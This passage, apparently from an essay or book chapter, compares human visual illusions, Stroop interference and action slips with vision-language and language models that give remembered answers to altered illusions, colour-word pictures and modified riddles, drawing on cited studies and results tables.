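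Researchers still dispute how much culture affects visual illusions. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people from a Namibian town and from rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences on other illusions, including the café wall, in which straight lines between rows of offset tiles look tilted. So culture may well affect some illusions, though the case that it creates the Müller-Lyer illusion is weak. Either way, people who see the Müller-Lyer illusion and people who don't can agree that the lines are equal once they measure them.

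### Pictures that only resemble illusions

Vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, can be hard to test on famous illusions because the pictures and their explanations are all over the internet, so a model may answer correctly from memory. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) avoided this by making look-alikes of ten famous illusions with the trick removed. In the look-alike of the Müller-Lyer figure, the lines have fins but plainly differ in length. An ordinary duck replaces the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Ullman also made simpler control pictures and asked eight models plain questions, such as which line is longer.

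The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the controls. The other five models were less consistent and often got the controls wrong. The added phrase was false, and a person might have trusted it too, so the answers to the questions without it are better evidence. Ullman didn't test any people, reasoning that lines of obviously different lengths would not fool them.

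In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested 52 people as well as models. They asked two questions about each picture, such as which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 21 of 28 genuine illusions, a higher rate than for the most common human answers. On the look-alikes of those 21, in which, for example, one circle really was bigger, it got both right three times. Claude 3.5 got both right on 17 genuine illusions and on none of the matching look-alikes. The most common human answer was right for every look-alike. On the look-alikes, both models mostly repeated the answers that fitted the genuine illusions.

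### How newer models do

Later studies found the same error in stronger models, though not in all of them. Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five models on six illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). The models averaged 78% accuracy on the originals and 24% on versions altered to reverse the correct answer. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the altered versions than on the originals.

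Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They also made the same alterations to pictures without the misleading pattern, such as two unequal circles with no other circles around them. A model scored only if it correctly answered both whether two things were the same and whether they were different. These are the percentages for five of the models:

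| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Altered, without the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 11 |

GPT-5 detected the alteration about half the time without the pattern, but hardly ever with it. Some alterations were too slight for people to notice reliably, which may explain some of the errors in the last column but not the gap between the last two columns. The small Qwen model did badly with or without the pattern, so its problem seems to be poor vision rather than reliance on memory. Haiku, a smaller model than Opus, relied on memory much less.

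*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested two models from the autumn of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. When asked about the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked how the picture looked, both models usually gave the illusory answer, even if the prompt had just stated the truth. Watanabe also reversed the misleading elements, for example by swapping the fins between the two lines, and Sonnet's answers switched sides accordingly on the Müller-Lyer figure and several others.

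This is much like the carpenter's report that the lines are equal but one looks longer. But a model that had only read about the illusion could give the same answers by noting which line has the spreading fins. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiment also doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 would pass Ullman's test on the Müller-Lyer figure, because the lines with fins were always equal in length, so the remembered answer was correct. Watanabe did include some lines that differed in length by 10%, and Sonnet nearly always picked the longer one, but those lines had no fins.

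On some other figures, the models clearly reported illusions that were not there. In the Kanizsa figure, three discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the triangle for human viewers, the models still reported one at least 90% of the time. They also reported movement or shimmering in two patterns that should look still, in at least 94% of cases. Watanabe tested only these two models, both from Anthropic, and no human viewers.

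### Failing to see, failing to look, or answering from habit

Measuring the lines changes the carpenter's belief about them but not how they look to her. In the look-alike tests, the model gives the same answer even though the picture has changed. It may be unable to detect the change, may not be examining the picture closely enough, or may be giving the usual answer regardless of the picture.

Poor vision probably explains the weakest models' errors. It can't be the whole explanation for a stronger model if that model notices the same change once the famous pattern is gone. Vo and colleagues also looked inside a small open model, using pictures of animals with an extra leg instead of illusions. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that processes images, and it told five-legged animals from four-legged ones 95% of the time. A classifier trained on the last layer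 of the language model was right 89% of the time. The model did no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. So the information was still present in the last layer but hardly affected the answer. This does not prove that the model could have used it, since the classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled pictures. The model also scored only about 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five.

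If models erred because they failed to look carefully, telling them to look more carefully should help. When Vo and colleagues asked five models to double-check their answers, accuracy across all tasks, most of which involved counting, rose by less than three percentage points. Sun and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's score on altered size illusions rose by 64 points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. The rise could mean that GPT-5 saw the difference once the instruction had suppressed its memory, as Sun and colleagues conclude. It could also mean that GPT-5 only switched its standard answer from "same" to "different", which would produce the same rise and fall. Three smaller Qwen models improved on both kinds of picture, as we would expect if they were looking more carefully.

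The best evidence that models answer from habit is a case in which the model did examine the picture. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested models from Google's Gemini Flash family, with tools for drawing on a picture and enlarging parts of it. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed because other lines radiate behind them. Some of the test pictures were altered versions in which the lines really were curved. The model would draw a straight line in the right place next to the curved one and enlarge the area so that the gap between them was clear. It would then often report that the curved line was straight, though Wang and Wang give no figure for how often. Watanabe, in a check before the main experiment, found that the illusion and its typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning before the models replied.

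The hypothesis that a familiar pattern triggers a remembered answer predicts such errors better than the hypothesis that the model falsely believes the picture is the famous illusion. The false belief would explain the pairs of answers that Shinozaki and colleagues collected, since someone who held it would say that one circle appears bigger but that the two are really the same size. But someone who held it should also give it up on seeing a straight line drawn beside a curved one, so it predicts the model's behaviour badly when the model keeps its answer. These errors are more serious than the Müller-Lyer illusion, because they affect what the model asserts about the picture and not only how it says the picture looks.

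People make a similar mistake. Ullman grants that someone who knows the famous illusions might glance at a look-alike and say that the two squares are equally bright. This is more like giving the stock answer to a familiar riddle than seeing an illusion, so the Müller-Lyer and hollow-mask illusions are poor precedents for excusing the mistake in a model. We excuse the person because we expect a closer look to change their answer, but the Gemini models often kept theirs after drawing the line.

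## Stroop interference

The Gemini models that drew a straight line beside a curved one often still gave the familiar answer afterwards. To make a familiar response conflict with the correct one in people, psychologists print the word "red" in blue ink and ask for the colour of the ink. Literate adults nearly always answer "blue", though more slowly than they name the colour of a blue square, whereas vision-language models often answer "red".

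### What happens in people

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had college students work through sheets of 100 colour words, each printed in a colour other than the one it named. In one experiment, 70 students read the words aloud. They took 43.3 seconds per sheet, compared with 41.0 seconds for the same words in black, a difference Stroop considered too small to be reliable. In another, 100 students named the ink colours instead. They took 110.3 seconds per sheet, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name the colours of 100 squares.

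The students were told to correct every mistake, and less than 1% of their answers on the conflicting words remained wrong. The 59% of students who left mistakes uncorrected averaged 2.6 each in 200 answers. The times include corrections made aloud, so false starts probably account for part of the 47-second delay.

In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) reviewed some 400 studies and repeated the colour-naming experiment with 40 people. Their average time rose from 59.8 to 102.3 seconds when the ink spelled the names of other colours. A word that matches its ink often speeds people up, but by much less than a conflicting word slows them down. Words unrelated to colour interfere very little. The effect is smaller when the word and the colour appear in separate places, or when people press a key instead of speaking. It is slight in first graders, peaks around the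 second or third grade as children learn to read, and then declines until about the age of 60.

### Why the word gets in the way

Stroop attributed the effect to practice. Adults have read far more words than they have named colours, and a printed word prompts one response, reading it, whereas a colour may prompt several, such as admiring an object or reaching for it. To test how fixed the effect was, Stroop had 32 students practise naming the ink colours of conflicting words for eight days. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. The practice also made ink colours interfere with reading. The students' time to read 50 words in conflicting inks rose from 19.4 to 34.8 seconds, then fell to 22.0 a day later.

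Many psychologists later thought that the word interferes because people read faster than they name colours, so "red" is ready first and blocks "blue". If so, showing the colour early enough should make it interfere with reading the word. MacLeod cites experiments in which the colour appeared up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and people read no more slowly. MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar also taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names, such as "green" for one shape and "pink" for another. At first, the colour of a shape interfered with naming the shape. After long practice, the shape interfered with naming the colour instead, although people never became faster at naming the shapes than at naming the colours.

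MacLeod therefore favoured a computer model by Jonathan Cohen, Dunbar and James McClelland, in which the word and the ink send activation along separate pathways towards the possible answers. Practice strengthens a pathway. The instruction to name the ink makes the ink's pathway more responsive. This is a simple form of cognitive control, the ability to adjust one's processing to a goal. The model responds once one answer has gathered enough activation.

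A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works when the word "red" appears in blue ink. Suppose that at full strength the word adds 12 points per step to "red" and the ink adds 6 to "blue". A pathway that the task doesn't require runs at a sixth of its strength, and the person speaks when one answer is 24 points ahead. When the task is to name the ink, "blue" gains 6 points per step and "red" gains 2, so "blue" extends its lead by 4 points per step and is 24 ahead after six steps. A plain blue square would take four steps. The word "blue" in blue ink would take three, because both pathways add to the same answer. Conflict therefore slows the response by two steps, which is more than the one step saved by agreement.

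If the task is to read the word, "red" gains 12 points per step and "blue" gains 1. The person says "red" after just over two steps, hardly later than if the word were printed in black. If the instruction had no effect and both pathways ran at full strength, a person trying to name the ink would wrongly say "red" after four steps. Naming the ink correctly therefore requires control to favour the weaker pathway, the one for naming ink.

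Nobody takes the 47-second delay to mean that the students misunderstood "name the colour", because they gave the right colour almost every time. Students who had misunderstood and read the words would have finished in about 43 seconds instead of 110. Their intention to name the ink predicts what they said, and the competition between pathways explains why it took them so long. The delay is a leak that affects the timing of the answer but not its content. Reading also isn't as encapsulated as the process behind the Müller-Lyer illusion seems to be, since practice and changes in what people expect both reduce the interference. For example, conflicting words interfere more when matching words are mixed in, apparently because people then pay some attention to the words as well as the ink.

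### Models that answer with the word

For *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, making 100 pictures. In 90 of them, the word conflicted with its ink. They first tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, two models that score how well a picture fits a caption, using ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color". On the conflicting pictures, the caption that named the right ink scored highest only 20% of the time with CLIP and 5.6% of the time with SigLIP-2. Both models were always right when the word and the ink agreed.

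Teker and colleagues also edited the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent a picture. Replacing the part for one word with the part for another always shifted CLIP's preference to the new word, while the same edit for ink colours worked 37% of the time. This difference resembles the strong and weak pathways of the human model, but CLIP had no instruction to ignore the word, and its preference for text has little to do with colour. When the researchers printed the nonsense word "zarp" and added it to the list of colours, CLIP chose it every time. A person might hesitate over "zarp" but wouldn't give it as the ink's colour. CLIP seems to be matching the text in the picture to the text in the caption.

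The other six models in the study could reply in words. When asked "What color is the word in this image?", LLaVA named only the ink colour for 54% of the conflicting pictures, InstructBLIP for 29%, and Kosmos-2 for none. The researchers counted the ink colour as the right answer, although they had left the question ambiguous on purpose because they thought people face the same ambiguity in the Stroop task. Stroop's students didn't face it, because they had explicit instructions and a ten-word practice sample. If someone points at "red" in blue ink and asks what colour the word is, "red" is a defensible reply. BLIP-2 gave both colours in 31% of cases, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red", which is arguably the best response to an unclear question. Answers to this question therefore can't show interference on their own.

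One of the six, Qwen2-VL, was also told clearly to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, and it was right 31% of the time. A shorter question about the ink, which didn't mention ignoring anything, raised this to 60%. Across nine wordings, the share of answers that named the ink ranged from 24% to 97%. Teker and colleagues attribute this to how specific and unambiguous the wording was, but that doesn't explain why "State the ink color of the letters" produced 37% and "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" produced 97%. Qwen2-VL could evidently detect the ink colour. Its failures under the clear instructions are harder to excuse than its replies to the ambiguous question, because "ignore the written word" can't sensibly be read as asking for that word.

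### Larger models and harder conflicts

A larger study found almost no Stroop effect in the ordinary task. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 models 4,410 questions about pictures with conflicting or agreeing cues. In the plain Stroop task, the models named the colour correctly 96.8% of the time when the word agreed with it and 93.1% when the word conflicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared reading with colour naming in 43 of the models, and 37 did about equally well at both.

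The models did much worse on pictures that were harder to judge than ink color. A misleading word over a photograph, such as "skateboard" on a tennis racket, lowered their accuracy at naming the object from 98% to 81%. When the word contradicted a quality such as a person's mood, accuracy fell from 97% to 56%. A "squared" version of the Stroop task, which adds a second conflict to each question, lowered accuracy from 59% to 37%, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

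Wang and colleagues use "computation" to mean a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. On the plain tasks, small models did worse when the cues conflicted, and large ones did about equally well either way. On the squared tasks, small models scored at chance either way, while large ones beat chance when the cues agreed and fell below it when they conflicted. Wang and colleagues compare this to experiments that make people respond at a fixed moment. With less than about 200 milliseconds to process the picture, people can only guess. With slightly longer they tend to follow the misleading cue, and after about 400 milliseconds they mostly overcome it. On this view, a large model given conflicting cues on a squared task is like a person who has to answer before they can overcome the misleading cue.

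The scores below chance could also mean that the model misunderstood the squared task, rather than understanding the instructions and failing to carry them out. If it consistently followed the wrong cue, it would do well when the cues agreed and badly when they conflicted. One could check this by asking the model to explain the rule, or by giving it a few worked examples first, as Stroop did with the students.

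### A question inside the picture

In *What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers moved the question itself. In the ordinary setting, the model saw a coloured word and received the question "What color is the text?" in its prompt. In the other, the picture contained both the word and the question, and the prompt only asked the model to answer the question in the picture. All 16 models gave the written word as the colour more often when the question was in the picture. These are the percentages for six of them, on pictures in which the two colours were fairly similar:

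| Model | Question in the prompt | Question in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 34.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27B | 3.5 | 62.5 |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0 | 83.5 |

The models rarely gave the exact colour in either setting, because the test used 59 colour names, including "denim" and "verdigris", and counted "blue" as wrong for denim. To separate interference from a poor colour vocabulary, Zhao and colleagues looked only at colours that each of five open models had named correctly when the question was in the prompt. When the question was in the picture, the models gave the written word for about 52% of these colours. The samples were small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%, but even 35% is far above the roughly 2% expected by chance.

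Zhao and colleagues argue that the models must understand the question, because they rarely gave the written word when the same question was in the prompt instead of the picture. But moving the question into the picture changes how it reads, because the picture then contains two pieces of text, one of them the question itself, printed in black. A picture that shows "What color is the text?" together with the word "bronze" can also look like a question with its answer filled in. Flipping or partly covering the word made models less likely to give it, which fits either explanation. Testing people on the same pictures would show how natural the question-and-answer reading is.

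### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ widely on how often models answer with the word, but much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked. Wang and colleagues gave their models two options and a definite task. Teker and colleagues mostly used an ambiguous question, free replies and small, older models. Zhao and colleagues' results fall between these two when the question is in the prompt, and are much worse when it is in the picture. A capable model asked plainly for the ink colour usually names it correctly, though less reliably than Stroop's students did.

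The interference that remains after allowing for unclear questions is less like the human effect than you would expect from the shared name. Rephrasing the instructions changes how strong the interference is in people, but it doesn't make a literate adult who understands the task go from naming the ink almost every time to naming it a third of the time, as it did with Qwen2-VL. A user who knows only that Qwen2-VL has been told to name the ink therefore can't predict whether it will.

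### Time, accuracy and control

Stroop interference slows people down but makes models less accurate, partly because the tests differ. Stroop's students could take as long as they liked over each word and correct themselves. People who have to answer too soon also make errors. A model that must reply at once with a single word has a roughly fixed amount of processing, so interference can only affect which answer it gives or how probable it makes that answer. If that limit causes the errors, the model should do better when it can do more processing before answering.

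Zhao and colleagues tested whether prompts could reduce Stroop errors in three open models when the question was in the picture. Asking InternVL3.5 to reason step by step cut the share of answers that gave the written word from 66% to 15.5%, and a warning about the Stroop effect brought it down to 9.5%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell from 44.5% to 13.5% and 4%. Most of the new answers were also wrong, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly replaced one kind of error with another. That may understate the improvement in InternVL3.5. The warning raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 9.5%, close to the 11.5% it had reached with the question in the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered much less, reaching 3% compared with 10.5% when the question was in the prompt. Reasoning doesn't always help. When part of the word was covered, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering identified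 the Stroop test but still gave the written word.

Step-by-step reasoning is closer to human control than extra parameters are. A person can apply more control to a hard word than to an easy one, whereas a model uses the same parameters for every question. Comparing small models with large ones is more like comparing children of different ages. First graders show little interference because they can barely read, second and third graders show the most, and older children learn to manage it. The large models may have been at the middle stage on the squared tasks.

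However, extra processing helps only if the instruction has already given the ink the advantage, or if the model uses the extra steps to give it one. In the worked example, the instruction cut the word's contribution from 12 points per step to 2. If the contribution had fallen only to 8, "red" would have gained 2 points on "blue" at every step, and further steps would have made the wrong answer more certain. Asking a model to reason sometimes seems to shift the advantage to the ink. The prompt is the closest counterpart to the task instruction in the human model, and its effect on Qwen2-VL was erratic.

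A model would match the human effect more closely if it always named the ink color but with less confidence when the word conflicts. Teker and colleagues suggest looking for this drop in confidence in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but they did not measure those probabilities. For models that reason before answering, one could also check whether they write more before answering "blue" when shown the word "red" in blue ink than when shown a blue square.

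## Slips of action and misread questions

People nearly always overcome the habit of reading in the Stroop task, but in daily life they fail to overcome habits more often. Psychologists call these errors slips, as when someone who means to post a letter on the way to work arrives at the office still carrying it. Slips resemble a model's stock answer to an altered picture more closely than the Stroop effect does, because the habit determines what the person does, not just how long it takes.

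### How a routine takes over

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents. In one example, Norman plans to stop at a fish shop on the drive home from the university. On Norman's account, the intention to go somewhere activates learned routines for steering, braking and following the route. Each routine runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger closely enough, so the driver can chat or listen to the radio and still get home. The route to the fish shop is almost the same, so the driver only has to add a routine for one turn. If that routine isn't active enough at the junction, the driver continues on the usual route and ends up "home, fishless".

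Norman calls this a capture error, because a better-learned sequence takes over from a similar one. The intention was sound and the routine worked as usual, but the driver did not check at the one point where the two routes differed. William James, whom Norman quotes, described absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and get into bed.

The psychologist James Reason also distinguishes slips, in which the plan is adequate but the action does not follow it, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* adds that fatigue, fear and noise make errors more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Reason asked people to keep diaries of their slips. When 189 healthy volunteers later did the same for a week, they recorded an average of 6.4 slips each, and those who felt more stressed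 did not record more. The true number is probably higher, because people cannot record slips they do not notice.

### A slip needs an intention

If Norman had meant to go straight home, the same drive would have been a success. We call it a slip because of what he intended, not because of how he steered or braked. The evidence for the intention comes from before and after the drive. A driver who wanted fish may have told someone so that morning, will be annoyed on reaching the house, and may go back out. We can predict the annoyance and the second trip from his intention, even though we would have predicted one turn wrongly.

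People often catch a slip as they make it. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who had planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, but put it on while thinking that this wasn't what they wanted to do. Norman infers from such cases that whatever monitors our actions must be separate from whatever selects and carries them out. For *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen collected nearly 600 errors from diaries and classified how people had discovered them. The collection can't show what share of slips people notice, because diaries leave out the slips that go unnoticed. But many slips are hard to miss for long, because the person doesn't get what they wanted.

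A defender who calls a model's error a slip therefore assumes that the model was trying to do something else. The defense is circular without separate evidence for that assumption, such as a correct answer to a more direct question or an unprompted correction.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett claims that we first explain a surprising action by missing information or a different goal. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back two cents too little. Stich finds it natural to assume that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Everyday talk about beliefs easily accommodates such errors, but Stich thinks Dennett's standard of ideal rationality cannot.

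It is hard to say what the boy believed, because several explanations fit the change he gave. Suppose a glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy returns a dime and a penny. He may believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the price is 14 cents. He may have correctly worked out 13 but believe that a dime and a penny make 13. Or he may have lost count while his hand was in the box.

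In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett replied that at such points there may be no exact belief to ascribe. This follows from his more general view, as Stich summarises it, that the idea of each belief having a single, precisely specified content is "a philosopher's myth".

Dennett's reply is right about some versions of the case. We could ask the boy what 25 minus 12 is and watch how much change he gives the next customer. If he says 11 and short-changes everyone who pays with a quarter, he has an ordinary false belief about the sum. But suppose he says 13, looks at the coins in the customer's hand and adds two pennies. Then nothing else he does depends on which false belief he held for those few seconds, or whether he held one at all. A realist may still expect to find the answer in the boy's brain, but someone who attributes beliefs in order to predict behaviour can leave the question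 open without predicting any less accurately.

The reply doesn't remove Stich's objection, however. "He got the change wrong" is a good explanation even if the boy had no exact false belief, and it still describes him in terms of beliefs and intentions. It implies that he knew he had received a quarter and was trying to return the right amount, and that we can expect him to correct the error when someone points it out. Dennett can accept all this only by letting an observer use the two stances together, with beliefs and desires explaining what the boy was doing and a fault in his arithmetic explaining why it went wrong. Apart from the one missing belief, the description in terms of beliefs and desires works. Someone who calls a language model a believer can excuse its errors in the same way only if its other answers are as settled as the boy's.

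Stich tolerates errors only if we can imagine making them. He describes Otto, who has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says he had memorised the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order. Stich thinks we would sooner look for a hidden motive than believe this. Yet Norman's classification includes intentions that are active but never triggered, and anyone who has driven past their turn knows roughly what that is like. Otto may still be to blame, but an error can seem unimaginable just because nobody has explained how it happens.

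### Questions answered too fast

People also slip when they answer questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 50 new questions of this type, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. They recruited 500 people and excluded 45 who had used a language model or other outside help. The rest gave the tempting answer 64% of the time and noticed the false assumption 26% of the time. In the original 1981 experiment, people gave the tempting answer 52% of the time.

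The 64% may overstate how often people slip. One question was who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church is, and counted "Gaudí" as a slip only if the model answered that correctly. They describe no such check for people, and someone who doesn't know where the church is hasn't slipped by accepting Madrid.

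The model results are now old, but they show how quickly this error became rarer. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 72% of the time. ChatGPT pointed out the false assumption 74% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4, more than three times as often as people did. Hagendorff and colleagues also ask whether pointing it out is always better, since conversation would be tiresome if people corrected every small error. Someone who answers "two" may be answering the question the speaker meant to ask.

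That excuse is weaker for a riddle that chat models became known for getting wrong. In the familiar version, a father dies in a car crash and his son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. They suggest that, broadly as in the Moses illusion, the question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

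The mechanism may well be similar, but the errors differ in how far they depart from the question. "Two" would be correct if the question named Noah instead of Moses, whereas "the surgeon is his mother" contradicts the altered riddle itself. Models have made the same kind of error with the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Given a simplified version that needs one crossing, some models have still sent the farmer back and forth.

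### Altered riddles in 2026

The best recent comparison comes from Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version only five people take an egg, so the sixth is simply left over. The researchers gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each, and gave six riddles each to 100 adults at Princeton. These are the percentages of correct answers:

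| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The scoring was fairly generous, since an inventive answer counted as correct if it solved the altered riddle. People mostly didn't look for a trick, even though they were also asked "How is this possible?" about something obviously possible, which could suggest that there was one.

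The models' errors have the main feature of Norman's capture errors. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. Each standard deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%. But memory doesn't fully explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the originals almost word for word, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered versions, and did slightly better on them than people. Something in Gemini's processing apparently made it less likely to give the remembered answer.

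The comparison also favours people because few of them seem to have known the riddles. They gave the standard answer to only 37% of the originals, and the researchers discarded eight responses from people who had met the riddle before. Someone who has never learned a riddle's standard answer can't give it out of habit. To match the models, the researchers would have to teach people the original riddles by heart and then present the altered versions among others.

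Other altered puzzles are less useful for studying slips. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 problems, includes a river crossing with a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held. The textbook solution no longer works, and the new one requires tracking five interacting constraints. A model that fails may have fallen back on the textbook solution, or may have tried to solve the new puzzle and couldn't. Fascendini and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making the altered riddles easier than the originals.

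### Errors per what?

The diary figure of about one slip a day is not directly comparable with the models' 49% error rate on altered riddles, because one is measured per day and the other per riddle. The choice of denominator can change whether people or models appear more error-prone.

Suppose a person performs 2,000 small routine actions a day, and in ten of them habit favors the wrong action, as on the road to the fish shop. These are the hard cases, and suppose all 0.91 slips a day happen in them. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 questions people ask a model is an altered version of something familiar, that the model gets 49.3% of those wrong, and that each user asks 20 questions a day. The 0.91 and the 49.3% come from studies, and the other figures are made up.

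| Errors of this kind | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Per hard case | 9.1% | 49.3% |
| Per action or answer | 0.046% | 0.049% |
| Per day, for one person or one user | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The model looks about five times worse in the first row, about equal in the second and about ninety times better in the third. If it answers a billion questions a day, it makes 493,000 of these errors daily.

The daily figures are useful for planning for the damage, and the rate per answer shows how often treating the model as a believer will mislead a user. But the rate per hard case is the best measure for deciding whether a belief or intention controls what a system does. A thousand uneventful drives home, for example, reveal little about whether the driver can remember to buy fish, because when habit and intention lead to the same action, success doesn't show which of them was responsible.

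The choice of hard cases can be unfair. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Famous riddles are a similarly awkward choice for models, because most of them appear many times in the training data. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, include cases that are hard for each, and ensure that both have learned the habit each question is meant to trigger.

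No existing study does all of this. Hagendorff and colleagues gave people and models the same questions, but their models are old and they checked only the models' knowledge. Fascendini and colleagues compared models from 2026 with people who mostly hadn't learned the riddles. The human participants in the GIM study could use AI, so their scores don't show how well people do unaided. Nobody seems to have kept a record like Reason's diaries for a model, counting all its tasks and the times it followed a habit instead of doing what it was asked. The evidence therefore supports only a limited conclusion about models responding without extended reasoning. Most of the 2026 models tested answer a familiar riddle instead of the question asked more often than people who barely know those riddles, but at least one does not.

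### Do models catch their own slips?

Fascendini and colleagues set no time limit for people, but they ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Their study therefore comes closer to testing first reactions in models than in people. The obvious next experiment is to let the same models reason at length about the same riddles.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that this would help. In the GIM study, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored about one unit higher on the benchmark's ability scale with a medium amount of thinking than with none. The whole leaderboard spans only about three units. Further thinking brought diminishing returns. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. Prompts asking for structured reasoning reliably improved models' answers, but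 did not bring them up to their near-perfect scores on the originals.

GPT-4 doesn't always need to write out its reasoning to answer correctly. Hagendorff and colleagues also used sums with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave will be half full. Many people say day 30, but the answer is day 59. GPT-4 got 95% of these sums right, and 88% when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. People got 38% right.

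Catching an error is different from avoiding it, and evidence that a model can do either is weaker the more help the model gets. Adding "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" raised the late GPT-3 model's success on Moses-type questions from 18% to 54%. But the instruction reveals that the question may contain an invalid assumption, and the driver at the fish-shop junction gets no such warning. Asking the model only to reread the question would be a better test, and an unprompted correction would be stronger evidence still. The models that recognised their own errors in proofs also had help, since someone asked them about each one.

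In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no hint. When a model confidently gives a wrong answer, they rephrase the question and vary the instructions and the randomness of the model's replies. If any version produces the right answer, they conclude that the model had access to the knowledge but failed to apply it, and they call the error a semantic illusion, after the Moses question. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. Techniques for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on the other errors, so the distinction seems to be real.

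As a test for slips, however, this is too generous, because a model can pass it by guessing. A model that has no idea of the answer but guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. Kim and colleagues used 30 rewordings of each question. On the questions they classed as semantic illusions, a Gemma model typically answered 17% of the rewordings correctly, and a Llama model 13%. The driver, by contrast, would say the fish shop every time if he were asked in ten different ways where he meant to stop. If a model gives the right answer to only one rewording in six or seven, it is hard to say that it knew the answer and slipped. The uncertainty about what it believes then extends well beyond the moment of the error, whereas the uncertainty about the boy ends as soon as he looks at the coins and adds two pennies.

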